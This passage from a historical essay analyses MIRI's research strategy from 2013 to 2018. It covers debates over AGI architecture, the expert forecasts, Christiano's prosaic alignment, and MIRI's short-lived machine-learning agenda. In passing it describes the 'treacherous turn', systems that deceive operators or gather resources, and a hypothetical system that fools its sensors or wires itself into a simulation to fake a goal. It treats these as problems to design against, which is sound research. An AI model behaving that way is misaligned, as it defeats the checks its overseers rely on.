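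The same reader then questioned whether there was anything for the theory to describe, and compared MIRI's search to the search for El Dorado. Soares expected practical AI systems to approximate some ideal, as a chess program approximates a search of the whole game tree. The reader answered that the human mind, the only known example of general intelligence, seems to be a collection of learned heuristics and a process that produces new ones, with no single ideal behind it. People manage without a rigorous method for reasoning about counterfactuals or explicit probabilities for unproved mathematics, so the reader argued that an AGI could too.

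Soares asked what the heuristics were supposed to achieve. He argued that anyone who knew how to generate good heuristics with limited computing power should be able to explain how to do it with unlimited power, and he had not seen an explanation that would reliably work. He conceded that people might succeed by adding heuristics until a system seemed intelligent, but he thought they would then be much more likely to end up with an unfriendly AI.

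This concession changes the argument. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory, so Soares could hardly deny that engineers might produce AGI without one. He claimed instead that an AGI produced that way would be dangerous. That is a good reason to want a theory before anyone builds AGI, but it is the design rationale, and it does not show that MIRI's results would help people who had built AGI without them.

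The reader also asked how far an AGI project would have to get before MIRI engaged with it, and whether MIRI might wait until it was too late. Soares said he would take note of any project that started to answer or dissolve his confusions about general intelligence. Strong performance alone would not meet this condition, because a neural network can become very good at recognising pictures or playing games without making counterfactuals any clearer. Each deep learning success could therefore raise $p$ for neural networks without giving Soares the evidence he was waiting for.

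### Whether unlimited computing power misleads

MIRI found its research problems by asking what researchers could not solve even with enormous computing power. Commenting on MIRI's July 2015 essay, Jacob Cannell, who thought AGI would probably resemble an artificial brain, objected that assuming so much power might make a problem harder. A machine with vast resources would try to predict the world far into the future, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially. If ten different things can happen at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible futures after twenty steps. Writing down a goal that makes sense across all of them may be nearly impossible.

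Cannell proposed starting with a small model of the world and a rough goal, and extending both together. He argued that this must be possible because children do it. Human DNA has no room for a complete set of adult values, and a newborn does not yet have the concepts those values refer to.

Soares replied that a programmer can always leave the extra computing power unused. Cannell answered that he had meant the difficulty of *finding* the right algorithm. For example, the practical way to simulate an infinite universe, which some computer games use, is to calculate only what the player can observe, so that the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the world. People who start by assuming unlimited computing power have no reason to look for that solution.

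Kaj Sotala, another participant, made the point more carefully. He granted that extra power might not make the problem harder, but thought that assuming it "might direct your attention towards wrong parts of the search space". His example was the diamond machine and its changing model of physics. AIXI can treat one detailed hypothesis as the true model of the world and derive everything else from it. A real system lacks the computing power to do this, so it has to keep several models and switch between them, using the detailed one only where the extra precision is worth the computing time.

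Sotala argued that such a system has no single true model, so the question of what happens when the true model turns out to contain no carbon atoms does not arise. Its designers instead have to make sure that the right arrangement of particles in the detailed model keeps corresponding to "carbon atom" in the coarser model, where the goal is defined. He expected anyone who built AGI to need a solution to this problem, and thought experimental machine learning was the best way to find one. Steinhardt, who had taken part in MIRI's 2013 strategy conversation, endorsed the comment.

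If Sotala was right, the problem did not meet MIRI's own requirement that nobody else was likely to solve it. Soares partly answered this in a footnote to MIRI's essay, writing that a brute-force method for building multi-level models would probably be easier to scale down to a real computer than AIXI's method of prediction. However, he did not have such a method. Sotala's optimism also overlooks part of the problem. Ordinary AI research has a strong incentive to make a system's models agree well enough for it to perform its tasks, and engineers will do so. But a system can perform well while pursuing something that only resembles diamond in the cases its makers have checked, and the incentive to prevent that is much weaker.

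One defender of MIRI's kind of research described how a theory that assumes unlimited computing power might still help people who train neural networks. Researchers would first design a safe agent around a perfect predictor, then ask whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. This would work if AGI had a separate part for prediction. A critic answered that someone might one day cobble together a dangerously capable AI and ask MIRI for safety features, and MIRI would have none that worked on a finite machine.

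### Pearl's graphs

Cannell thought that AI, like computer graphics, was a field of approximations. Graphics engineers judge a new rendering technique by trying it and looking at the result and how much computation it takes, rather than by proving that it is better than an old one. A complete graphics system combines a few simple principles with many special cases. Cannell expected the best designs for intelligence to be too complex for formal analysis as well.

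Soares replied that people could have said the same about the expert systems of the 1970s, which drew conclusions from databases of logical sentences by means of many improvised rules. Their builders were missing some concepts, and Judea Pearl and others later supplied them. Soares's example was Pearl's probabilistic graphical models, in which a diagram connects each variable to the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then a product of small pieces:

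$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A full table of probabilities for thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient has $2^{30}$ entries, more than a billion. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, at most $30 \times 2^3 = 240$ numbers are needed. Before this, programmers often had to invent their own rules for combining uncertainties, and the rules could contradict one another. Soares expected that AI still lacked several ideas this important.

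Cannell thought Soares had exaggerated Pearl's effect. As he remembered it, graphical models soon replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while improvised systems continued for decades in robotics, vision, speech recognition and games. He credited neural networks with finally replacing those systems across most of the field. The finished networks were more complex than the expert systems, but training produced that complexity automatically, and the code people had to write was much simpler.

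He was partly wrong about the history, since the leading speech recognisers had used hidden Markov models, a simple kind of graphical model, since the 1980s, but his wider point still holds. Pearl's work is a good example of theory that clarified a confused subject, so it supports the deconfusion rationale. It is weaker evidence for the generality claim, because the most successful systems of 2015 were not made of graphs that anyone could read. Engineers could use probability theory to train a network, but they could not find Pearl's variables and arrows inside it.

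### The programmer from the future

Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to describe a system that would reliably form such a model from data, and to walk him through the system's discovery of general relativity. He wasn't sure whether Cannell expected the same, and gave him another answer the programmer might offer: "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

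The large language models of the 2020s fit that answer rather well, but Cannell did not predict it. He replied that the programmer would describe various networks, some like the brain and some not, and would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". He imagined the programmer pointing to the part of the network where a goal had just changed. So both men expected the builders of AGI to understand it. Soares thought that understanding would require new theory, while Cannell thought it would come from experience with learning systems. Soares deserves credit for naming the third possibility, but he mentioned it only as something Cannell might believe and did not say what MIRI's research would contribute if it happened.

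Cannell asked almost exactly that in the same discussion. If AGI could take the form of an artificial brain, he wrote, then a theory that guaranteed safety for AGI in general should also guarantee it for artificial brains. If the theory was narrower, he wanted to know which types of AGI it covered. He called these "scope questions" the key ones. Soares said he had no time to reply to everything and answered only the argument about heuristics, so his silence on scope is weak evidence about what he thought. Cannell's questions were the most direct challenge in the exchange to MIRI's "regardless of their architecture" claim, which MIRI had made on the same page.

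### Testing safety on weaker systems

Cannell also thought that Soares made safety harder than necessary by asking for high confidence before testing began. He suggested that researchers could test a population of a hundred childlike AGIs, keep the safest designs, and repeat the process with larger and more intelligent populations. Eli Sennesh, another reader, replied that this would work only if researchers could state a safety property so that evidence from a system with few resources would still apply to one with many. Soares endorsed this reply.

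If each AGI has a 3% chance of behaving dangerously, a hundred independent ones will all behave well about 5% of the time, so a test in which all hundred behave well cannot rule out a 3% rate. Larger tests could rule out lower rates, but they would still be tests of the weaker systems. Another commenter raised the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has enough trust and power to stop doing so. A designer who keeps the systems that pass the test might then select for systems that are good at passing it.

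Cannell replied that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human populations either. He wanted researchers to treat safety as a matter of degree and to use experiments to develop a theory of how traits such as altruism change as agents become more capable. Sennesh agreed that experiments are valuable, but he counted their use as science only when researchers use small experiments to find the laws that govern large ones, not when they observe that a system works and release it.

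By the end they were fairly close. Both wanted a theory of how safety changes with capability, and Sennesh even thought researchers might prove something about it. He had in mind theorems saying that a certain design becomes less certain about its values, and so more cautious, as its resources grow. His model was a standard kind of guarantee for learning programs, "probably approximately correct" learning. If one of $N$ candidate rules is exactly right, a learner that picks any rule consistent with $m$ random examples will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

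$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln N + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

With $2^{100}$ candidate rules and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, about 7,400 examples are enough. The result does not depend on how the learner works, so it has the generality MIRI wanted, yet it is about systems that learn from limited data.

A critic pointed out that the standard theory covers only learning from labelled examples, not learning over time. It also assumes that later cases come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption fails where safety matters most, when a more powerful system encounters situations that its predecessors never did. Sennesh called extending the theory to harder settings an open research problem. His suggestion still shows that theory-first research did not have to start with idealized agents. A mathematician in 2015 who wanted results that would still hold after a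 change of architecture could have studied learning itself.

In March 2016, a difficulty emerged that neither side had mentioned. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written during the match between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, described games that look even to human players but that the machine eventually wins. Yudkowsky later added that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had partly invalidated the article. If strong systems do play like this, though, human testers cannot judge a stronger system just by watching it, because they may miss the point of a move until the game is over.

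### What the results of 2012–2016 showed

Premise 1 of MIRI's argument was about ignorance, which deep learning reduced a good deal in these four years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. Researchers in computer vision soon took up the method. The result showed that an old idea worked much better with more data and faster hardware, though the contest tested only image labelling.

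DeepMind's work on Atari games was closer to general intelligence. Its network received only the image on the screen and the score, and learned by trial and error which moves raised the score. By early 2015 DeepMind had trained the same design, with the same settings, on 49 games, and it reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. It made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must complete a long series of steps before scoring. An observer could see that one method could learn many tasks but was poor at long plans.

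Go was a clearer surprise. In July 2015 Cannell had listed most Go programs among the systems that neural networks had not yet replaced. Top professionals could still beat the best programs after giving them a three-stone head start. That October AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. The encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites a remark by Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, that experts had thought such a victory was ten years away. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blogger who had projected the progress of game programs admitted that he had expected humans to stay ahead at Go until at least 2030. He attributed the "nonlinear jump" to convolutional networks.

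Even DeepMind was unsure beforehand. Gibney (2016) reported AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui that January and quoted a member of the team who would be very disappointed to lose in March but thought humans might have tricks that AlphaGo could not train for. Gibney also quoted someone who contrasted AlphaGo, which had "picked up things for itself", with a hand-written program, whose makers know its every nuance. MIRI worried about this feature of neural networks, which was also why they succeeded here.

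It was still reasonable to doubt that AGI was near. After AlphaGo's first game against Lee, Irpan (2016) warned on Facebook that nobody could infer a 5–0 result from one game, let alone AGI within a few years. Lee later won a game. Karnofsky's 2011 point still applied, since a program can practise Go in a perfect simulation but has no such simulation of the real world. In the discussion of MIRI's essay, Sennesh had written that nobody he knew of sincerely believed deep networks were about to produce a self-improving superintelligence.

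Expert surveys also supported this view. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2022, and a 50% chance by 2040. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The combined forecast of the 352 who replied gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years.

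These forecasts concern the date of AGI, not its architecture. Müller and Bostrom came closer to asking about architecture when they asked which approaches might contribute most, allowing several answers. About 40% of respondents chose artificial neural networks, somewhat fewer than chose cognitive science, and about a third chose methods that were then completely unknown. Respondents could choose neural networks without expecting AGI to be one, so these figures don't directly give a value of $p$, but they do suggest that neural networks were one of several serious candidates at the start of the period.

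On this evidence, $p = 0.2$ was a defensible guess in 2013 for the probability that AGI would be built mainly by training large neural networks. By the end of 2016 it needed a much better argument, and 0.8 would have been hard to defend in either year. These are judgements, and they depend on what counts as the same paradigm. Someone might have been fairly confident that AGI would contain neural networks but doubtful that the methods of 2016 would be enough without a fundamentally new idea.

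### The AlphaGo thread and prosaic alignment

In March 2016 the match prompted an online discussion of what MIRI should do. The person who started it thought Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Another participant concluded that AI progress was more gradual and predictable than they had all believed, and that a sudden breakthrough in somebody's garage was probably not the main danger. This participant suggested studying how well modern networks cope with unfamiliar cases, forecasting what they would soon be able to do, and working out which parts of the safety problem would then become easy or hard, and asked whether anyone at MIRI was doing this.

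A participant who had opposed MIRI's move into AI research from the beginning asked what good it would do. MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, so machine-learning researchers had little reason to trust its judgement. They also had little incentive to stop racing for the next milestone and work on safety. The participant thought MIRI was betting on "the off chance" that its contrarian approach to AI would prove much easier or better than the mainstream one, which looked increasingly unlikely but was still possible.

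That description comes from an outsider, but it dates from the time, and it does not match the generality claim. Theory that is useful for every architecture would still be useful if neural networks won, whereas a bet on a different approach to AI would fail. So at least one well-informed observer in early 2016 thought MIRI was relying on the design rationale, eight months after Soares had promised results that would be useful regardless of architecture. Someone else in the discussion defended the choice as a reasonable hedge given what people knew then, and considered the criticism hindsight.

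The only developed alternative anyone mentioned came from Paul Christiano, who was working on ways to train AI systems to defer to people. He proposed that a person train a weak AI, then the person and that AI together train a stronger one, and so on. He aimed for a fairly low standard, an AI that wants to defer to human views and has a rough understanding of how people want to handle uncertainty. The sceptic doubted that this was achievable, since the first AI in the chain would be less capable than a human and would have to help train its successor. Christiano replied that a system could refer unclear cases to people and did not need a correct philosophy to remain under their control.

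Christiano's proposals depended on training but not on the details of the AI technology, so researchers could pursue generality without idealized agents. Soares had acknowledged a similar idea in a footnote to his essay. He wrote that, instead of assuming unlimited computing power, others advocated asking whether aligning an AI reduces to reliably predicting human behaviour.

Later in 2016 Christiano published "Prosaic AI alignment", which turned this approach into a direct argument about research priorities. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce the kind of thinking people do quickly, and that training it together with simple mechanisms for memory and attention would produce the rest. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and building it might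 not teach anyone how, because the builders would only be scaling up methods they already had. Christiano therefore thought alignment research should probably concentrate on this case.

His argument responds to the agenda's claim that researchers could hardly begin to align real systems without working designs for them. If prosaic AGI is plausible, researchers already have part of the design, and those who cannot make progress with it now have no reason to expect that waiting will help. The argument does not require prosaic AGI to be likely, since a plausible case that few people are working on may deserve more effort than a likelier one that many are working on. Soares, by contrast, had dismissed work on existing systems because it lacked a *high* chance of being relevant.

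Yudkowsky had already given MIRI a reply in 2013, when he said he knew of no technique for turning a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI. Someone who believes this can accept a high $p$ and still reject prosaic alignment, because work on an impossible task has little value, however likely the task is to come up. Christiano argued that researchers should find out whether prosaic alignment was possible, since they might have no other kind of AGI to align. He did not claim to have shown that it was.

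### Some illustrative numbers

The arguments above are about the sizes of a few quantities, and a simple model shows how much each one matters. As before, $p$ is the chance that AGI comes from the current paradigm, $c$ is the share of paradigm-specific work that stays useful if it doesn't, and $t$ is the value of theory. If paradigm-specific work is worth 1 when AGI comes from the current paradigm, its expected value is $p + (1-p)\,c$.

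Suppose that a tenth of the specific work survives a change of paradigm, so $c = 0.1$. The work is worth 0.28 if $p$ is 0.2 and 0.82 if $p$ is 0.8. If theory is worth 0.5 whatever happens, the two are equal when

$$p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.5, \qquad p = \frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.44$$

On these numbers, theory was the better choice in 2013 for someone who put $p$ at 0.2, and anyone whose estimate had passed 0.44 by 2016 should have switched to specific work. The numbers are all invented, and $c$ matters as much as $p$. If half the specific work would survive, theory valued at 0.5 never comes out ahead. Amodei suggested in 2013 that safety need not be built in at the lowest level of processing. That is a reason to expect a higher $c$, since methods that work at a higher level might carry over to a different kind of machine.

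In the model so far, theory has the same value under every architecture. Yudkowsky's doubts about helping an arbitrary AGI project are a reason to question that assumption. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky asked whether the mathematics was likely to affect the outcome directly and whether MIRI was trying to reach the right people. He suggested that MIRI had two goals, to do useful work and to attract a suitable community, and Yudkowsky answered "I guess so". Recruiting good researchers has some value under any paradigm, but the mathematical results would be worth less if careless builders built AGI first with an opaque network.

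If theory is worth 0.2 when AGI is a neural network and 0.6 otherwise, its expected value is $0.2\,p + 0.6\,(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.40, against 0.55 for specific work, and the break-even point falls from 0.44 to about 0.38. Each success of deep learning now lowers the expected value of theory as well as raising that of specific work.

| Chance that the current paradigm leads to AGI | Specific work | Theory, if equally useful everywhere | Theory, if less useful for networks | Best share of effort for theory |
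|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 10% |

The last column uses the second version of theory's value and adds diminishing returns. Without them, the model would put all the effort into whichever option is worth more, which is bad advice for a field where the first few researchers on a neglected problem usually find the easiest results. Suppose instead that the return on each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort. If $s$ is the value of specific work and $x$ the share of effort spent on theory, the total is

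$$t\sqrt{x} + s\sqrt{1-x}$$

This is largest when $x/(1-x) = t^2/s^2$. At $p = 0.5$, theory should get about 35% of the effort even though it is worth less than specific work, and the mixture yields 0.68, compared with 0.55 for specific work alone. At $p = 0.8$, theory should still get a tenth. Someone who put $p$ at 0.2 should still have wanted more than a fifth of the effort to go to neural networks.

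Pessimism about neural networks also changes the result. Suppose nobody can do much to make them safe, so that specific work is worth only 0.3 when its paradigm wins. At $p = 0.8$ its expected value is then about 0.25, slightly below the 0.28 for theory. Theory is again the better choice, but only because both options have become poor. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of opaque systems would see the choice roughly this way, and better evidence about $p$ would not change their mind.

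The model also leaves out timing. The average survey estimate put AGI decades away, which seems to favour theory first, since work on a particular architecture could wait until the architecture was clearer. But the 10% chance of AGI by 2022 deserved extra weight. AGI that soon would probably use known methods, because a new paradigm would have little time to appear and mature. It would also leave no time to make up for work left undone in 2014. A person who put $p$ at 0.4 overall might have put it at 0.8 for AGI within ten years, and should have given some weight to the higher figure when deciding what to do first.

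The proportions in the table apply to the whole field, not to each group in it. MIRI had a research team of three in 2015, chosen for their skill in mathematics, and it could sensibly have specialised in theory if others were covering neural networks. Soares knew that others were, but he did not present MIRI's work as part of a hedge, and his reason for ranking the problems of deep learning lower did not depend on who else was working on them.

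## 2016–2018: a second agenda on machine learning, and what became of it

In March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Jessica Taylor of MIRI came to think that AI safety researchers should spend more time on machine-learning systems. Some other researchers began to expect AGI sooner at about the same time. Taylor discussed the question with Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others and drew up a list of problems, as she recalled in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017). In May, MIRI (2016) announced that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, would spend most of their time on these problems for at least a year.

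Taylor's reason in the announcement follows from the argument's first premise. She wrote that MIRI's general agenda was agnostic about when AI would match human reasoning and about "whether or not such systems will resemble present-day machine learning (ML) systems". But progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods could be powerful and general, so MIRI would also ask what to do if methods like these led to AGI. In terms of the inequality, $p$ had risen for neural networks, and MIRI planned to move effort towards them.

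In July, MIRI announced the finished agenda in *New paper* and promised to spend about half of its research time on it. MIRI expected the new agenda to help more if advanced AI came fairly soon and descended fairly directly from the machine learning of the time. It called the older agenda, renamed "Agent Foundations", "more agnostic about when and how advanced AI will be developed". This comparison is a mild form of the generality claim. It implies that the older theory was not the best preparation for every architecture, so it is weaker than what Soares had promised donors a year earlier.

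### What the new agenda assumed

In an August strategy update from MIRI (2016), Soares wrote that the researchers would look for formal models and theoretical tools that would help if highly capable AI systems were "qualitatively similar to present-day machine learning systems". They were assuming this similarity rather than predicting it. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a workshop that month, listed as assumptions only that future systems *might* be substantially similar to current ones and that AGI *might* come soon.

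The agenda itself, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), contains eight problems. Two of them, on learning when to ask for help and on goals that refer to the outside world, show best what kind of research it was. The others were how to make a system:

- imitate a person reliably
- report on its own actions so that a person can judge them
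- learn concepts without strange borderline cases
- avoid large side effects
- stop optimizing once it has done well enough
- have no incentive to deceive its operators or gather resources

Any solution had to keep working for systems much more capable than those of 2016. The researchers wanted guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes no significant mistakes", which is far more than most users of machine learning ask for.

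"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published the same summer by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set out a more practical agenda of experiments on the learning systems of the day. MIRI explained that agent foundations started with the least understood long-term problems, whereas Amodei and Olah's group started with those that applied most directly to existing systems. Taylor's agenda fell between the two, because she and her co-authors chose problems with machine learning in mind but still planned to work mainly with theory.

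### Learning when to ask

Taylor and colleagues introduced one of their problems with an old parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network performed suspiciously well. Researchers found that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better learner would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds and would query a person about the first one it encountered.

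A method from 2008 called KWIK ("knows what it knows") does this in simple cases. The learner starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses and discards each one that conflicts with a label it has received. If the remaining hypotheses agree about a new picture, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and a person supplies the label. If one hypothesis on the list is exactly right and people never mislabel anything, the learner never makes a mistake, and it asks at most $N-1$ questions because each one removes at least one wrong hypothesis.

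A KWIK learner may have to ask many questions to avoid ever making a mistake. A learner that always follows the majority of its remaining hypotheses makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of them. With a thousand hypotheses, it makes no more than nine mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need 999 questions. The problem is much worse for a neural network, because its weights have an astronomical number of possible settings. Some of these will fit every label so far and still disagree about almost any new picture, so the KWIK learner would keep asking.

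The assumption that one of the hypotheses is right is also a problem. Suppose the only hypotheses left are "Soviet tanks" and "bright pictures", but the user cares whether the tank is armed. The two hypotheses agree about an unarmed Soviet tank in the sun, so the learner gives a confident wrong answer without asking the user. The real world is more complicated than any list of hypotheses a machine could hold, so the right one will usually be missing.

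Taylor and Ryan Carey, who joined MIRI that autumn, worked out some ideas on this problem. In 2017 she thought they had probably reached a dead end, though she was not highly confident.

### A sandwich in the room

Machine-learning systems usually have goals defined by the data they receive, such as a reward signal or camera images. Taylor and colleagues asked how a system could instead learn a goal about the world itself, such as putting a sandwich in a room. This problem resembles Soares's diamond machine problem, except that the system learns its model of the world, and people show it an example of what they want instead of defining it.

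A person puts a real sandwich in the room and notes which state $G$ the system's model is then in. The system also learns a function $\varphi$ that compresses every state into a short list of numbers. Its score for a state $S$ is higher the closer that state is to the example:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert$$

The proposal's success depends on $\varphi$. In state $A$, the system has brought a real sandwich. In state $B$, it has put a printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has fooled the person who presses a button when there is food. The sensors give the same readings in both states, but the readings would differ if the system moved the camera. The researchers therefore suggested choosing a $\varphi$ that helps predict what the system would observe after each of its possible actions, which should distinguish $A$ from $B$.

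It fails for a state $C$, in which the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a simulated room that always behaves like the real one in $A$. All its future observations are then the same as in $A$, so $\varphi$ may treat the two states as identical. To prevent this, the researchers proposed that $\varphi$ should change only slowly from one moment to the next. Let $C^-$ be the state just before $C$, when the system can still leave the simulation and see an empty table. By the triangle inequality,

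$$\lVert \varphi(C) - \varphi(A) \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert \varphi(C^-) - \varphi(A) \rVert - \lVert \varphi(C) - \varphi(C^-) \rVert$$

If $C^-$ is 10 units from $A$ and $\varphi$ can move only 1 unit per step, then $C$ is at least 9 units from $A$. But the limit applies to each step separately, so after ten steps inside the simulation $\varphi$ could have drifted all the way to $\varphi(A)$, and a function chosen to predict observations would tend to drift that way. Taylor and colleagues presented the idea as something to explore and said that researchers still had to formalize and test it.

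Neither problem is specific to neural networks. KWIK applies to any learner that has a list of hypotheses, and the sandwich proposal applies to any system that learns a model of its surroundings. Much of the agenda would therefore have kept its value if AGI had come from some other kind of learning system. This is a reason to doubt the obsolescence claim, and it comes from an agenda that MIRI's own researchers wrote for one paradigm.

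### How much work MIRI did

Soares recorded his forecasts of MIRI's progress and later compared them with the results. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, scores progress in each area from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress"), based on the area's largest technical result. Most research on the machine-learning agenda counted as error tolerance or value specification.

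| Area | 2015 | 2016, expected | 2016, achieved | 2017, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and models of a world that contains the agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In 2016, only the two areas that belonged mostly to the new agenda fell short of their forecasts. Work on the older theory met or beat its forecasts, mainly because of logical induction. Soares expected only limited progress on machine learning in 2017, less than a year after MIRI had promised to spend half of its research time on it.

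MIRI spent much less than half of its time on the agenda. Taylor wrote that although she officially led it, she had mostly worked on the mathematics and paper for logical induction, the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the danger that an idealized predictor might contain hostile hypotheses, and strategy. She expected this work to be worth more than the agenda, but admitted that it had made the official story somewhat misleading. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that she and LaVictoire had left, that Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined, and that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" as a result. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on tiling agents, and MIRI had assigned Demski and Benson-Tilsen to the older theory in 2016.

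The agenda had no separate score after that. MIRI (2017) placed most of it under "robust delegation", a new heading that also covered trust in successors. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives this heading 4 out of 5 for both 2016 and 2017, and credits much of the 2017 progress to work on the tiling problem. Since each score reflects the best result in its area, the merger was consistent with MIRI's method. But the later scores alone don't show that research on machine learning had nearly stopped.

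### Why it ended

MIRI's official explanation was that it still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than those in its other agendas. MIRI also reported that its largest saving against the 2017 budget came about because researchers who had worked on the agenda had left, on good terms.

Taylor said she had chosen the problems because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. They usually seemed solvable because a flawed method existed and people somehow did better. Researchers had felt a much stronger intuition that the logical problems must have solutions. For example, before anyone found logical induction, they could already suspect that some method would work in the long run. Her agenda also went "for the throat" by assuming powerful learning systems and trying to solve all of alignment with them, so the hardest parts, such as specifying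 a goal in the world, were present from the beginning.

Taylor also thought the problems did not suit purely theoretical work, which she preferred. A researcher can usually recognize a good answer about logical uncertainty by its mathematics, but she was not sure that any mathematical statement captured what the researchers wanted in the case of the sandwich. She had come to think that the essential problems were philosophically hard, and that formalizing current ideas about them would therefore fail.

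MIRI's work on the agenda was coming to an end while $p$ was rising, and none of these reasons is that neural networks had become less likely to lead to AGI. In April 2017, MIRI's senior staff expected AGI sooner than before and put more weight on AGI that shared features with current machine learning. They cited AlphaGo as evidence that existing methods met surprisingly few obstacles when people scaled them up.

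Tractability can justify this, since a fall in $v$ may outweigh a rise in $p$. But MIRI's evidence about $v$ came from a few people who preferred theory, worked on the problems part-time for about a year, and ran few experiments. It was good evidence that MIRI's theorists should stop, but much weaker evidence about what people with different skills could have done.

### A working reason, but not the main one

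In an online Q&A in October 2016, someone asked MIRI's staff how they would cover logic-based AI, neural networks and every other paradigm. Taylor replied that they "definitely" needed a way to deal with not knowing which paradigm would produce the first AGI (MIRI 2016). They used three strategies. They looked for abstractions that work across paradigms, such as asking how to use a very powerful learning system safely without knowing what is inside it. They prioritized the more promising kinds of AI, which then meant deep learning rather than logic-based programs. They also tried to formalize good reasoning and design algorithms that met the resulting standard. Soares largely endorsed her answer.

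Taylor's answer is better evidence than the 2015 essay that this reason guided MIRI's work. She was describing how she and her colleagues chose their research, and half the team had just changed its plans in the way she described. She was answering a leading question, so the exchange does not show how often MIRI's staff thought about paradigms unprompted, but it does show that they did not invent the reason after deep learning became dominant.

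Soares gave a different main reason during the same fundraising drive. He wrote for MIRI that its staff were fairly pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". He saw the designs that anyone could align as a small part of a very wide space of possible smarter-than-human systems. MIRI's theory was mostly meant to give the field ideas that would lead it towards those designs. A colleague explained that the machine-learning agenda was for a pessimistic scenario in which AGI came soon and used technology not much more principled than the deep learning of the day.

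This is the design rationale, and it explains the sequence of events better than the generality claim does. The generality claim alone gave no reason to begin a separate agenda for neural networks. Soares, however, saw AGI made of neural networks as a bad outcome that warranted some preparation in case it happened. When that preparation proved difficult, MIRI's staff went back to trying to avoid the outcome.

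In 2017 MIRI began recruiting software engineers and started several new lines of research that relied on programming and experiments, so it did not simply return to pure theory. It kept many of the results private, partly because it feared they might speed up the arrival of AGI. Until late 2018, outsiders could therefore see that MIRI was doing less work on its published machine-learning agenda, but not what had replaced it.

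### Dewey's assessment

The most careful outside assessment of MIRI's theory in these years came from Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Dewey published it in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for highly reliable agent design. They found most of their detailed versions neither persuasive nor faithful to MIRI's views, so he used a simple one:

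1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect, and people may be unable to correct a system once it is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. So designers need to understand deeply what they are doing, and such an account is where to start.

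This is a version of the deconfusion rationale. Dewey compared it with the case for basic science, which had produced the work of Maxwell, Einstein and Turing. He did not say there that theory should come first because nobody knows what architecture AGI will have. Since he had discussed these questions with MIRI's researchers for five years, the omission is fair evidence that they did not usually lead with that argument.

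Dewey's own view did depend partly on architecture. He doubted that early advanced systems would be understandable in MIRI's terms, especially if they came soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone to design or repair a real one. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this much weaker help than MIRI was aiming for. He gave the theory some chance of being useful, in large part because AGI might look nothing like the systems of 2017.

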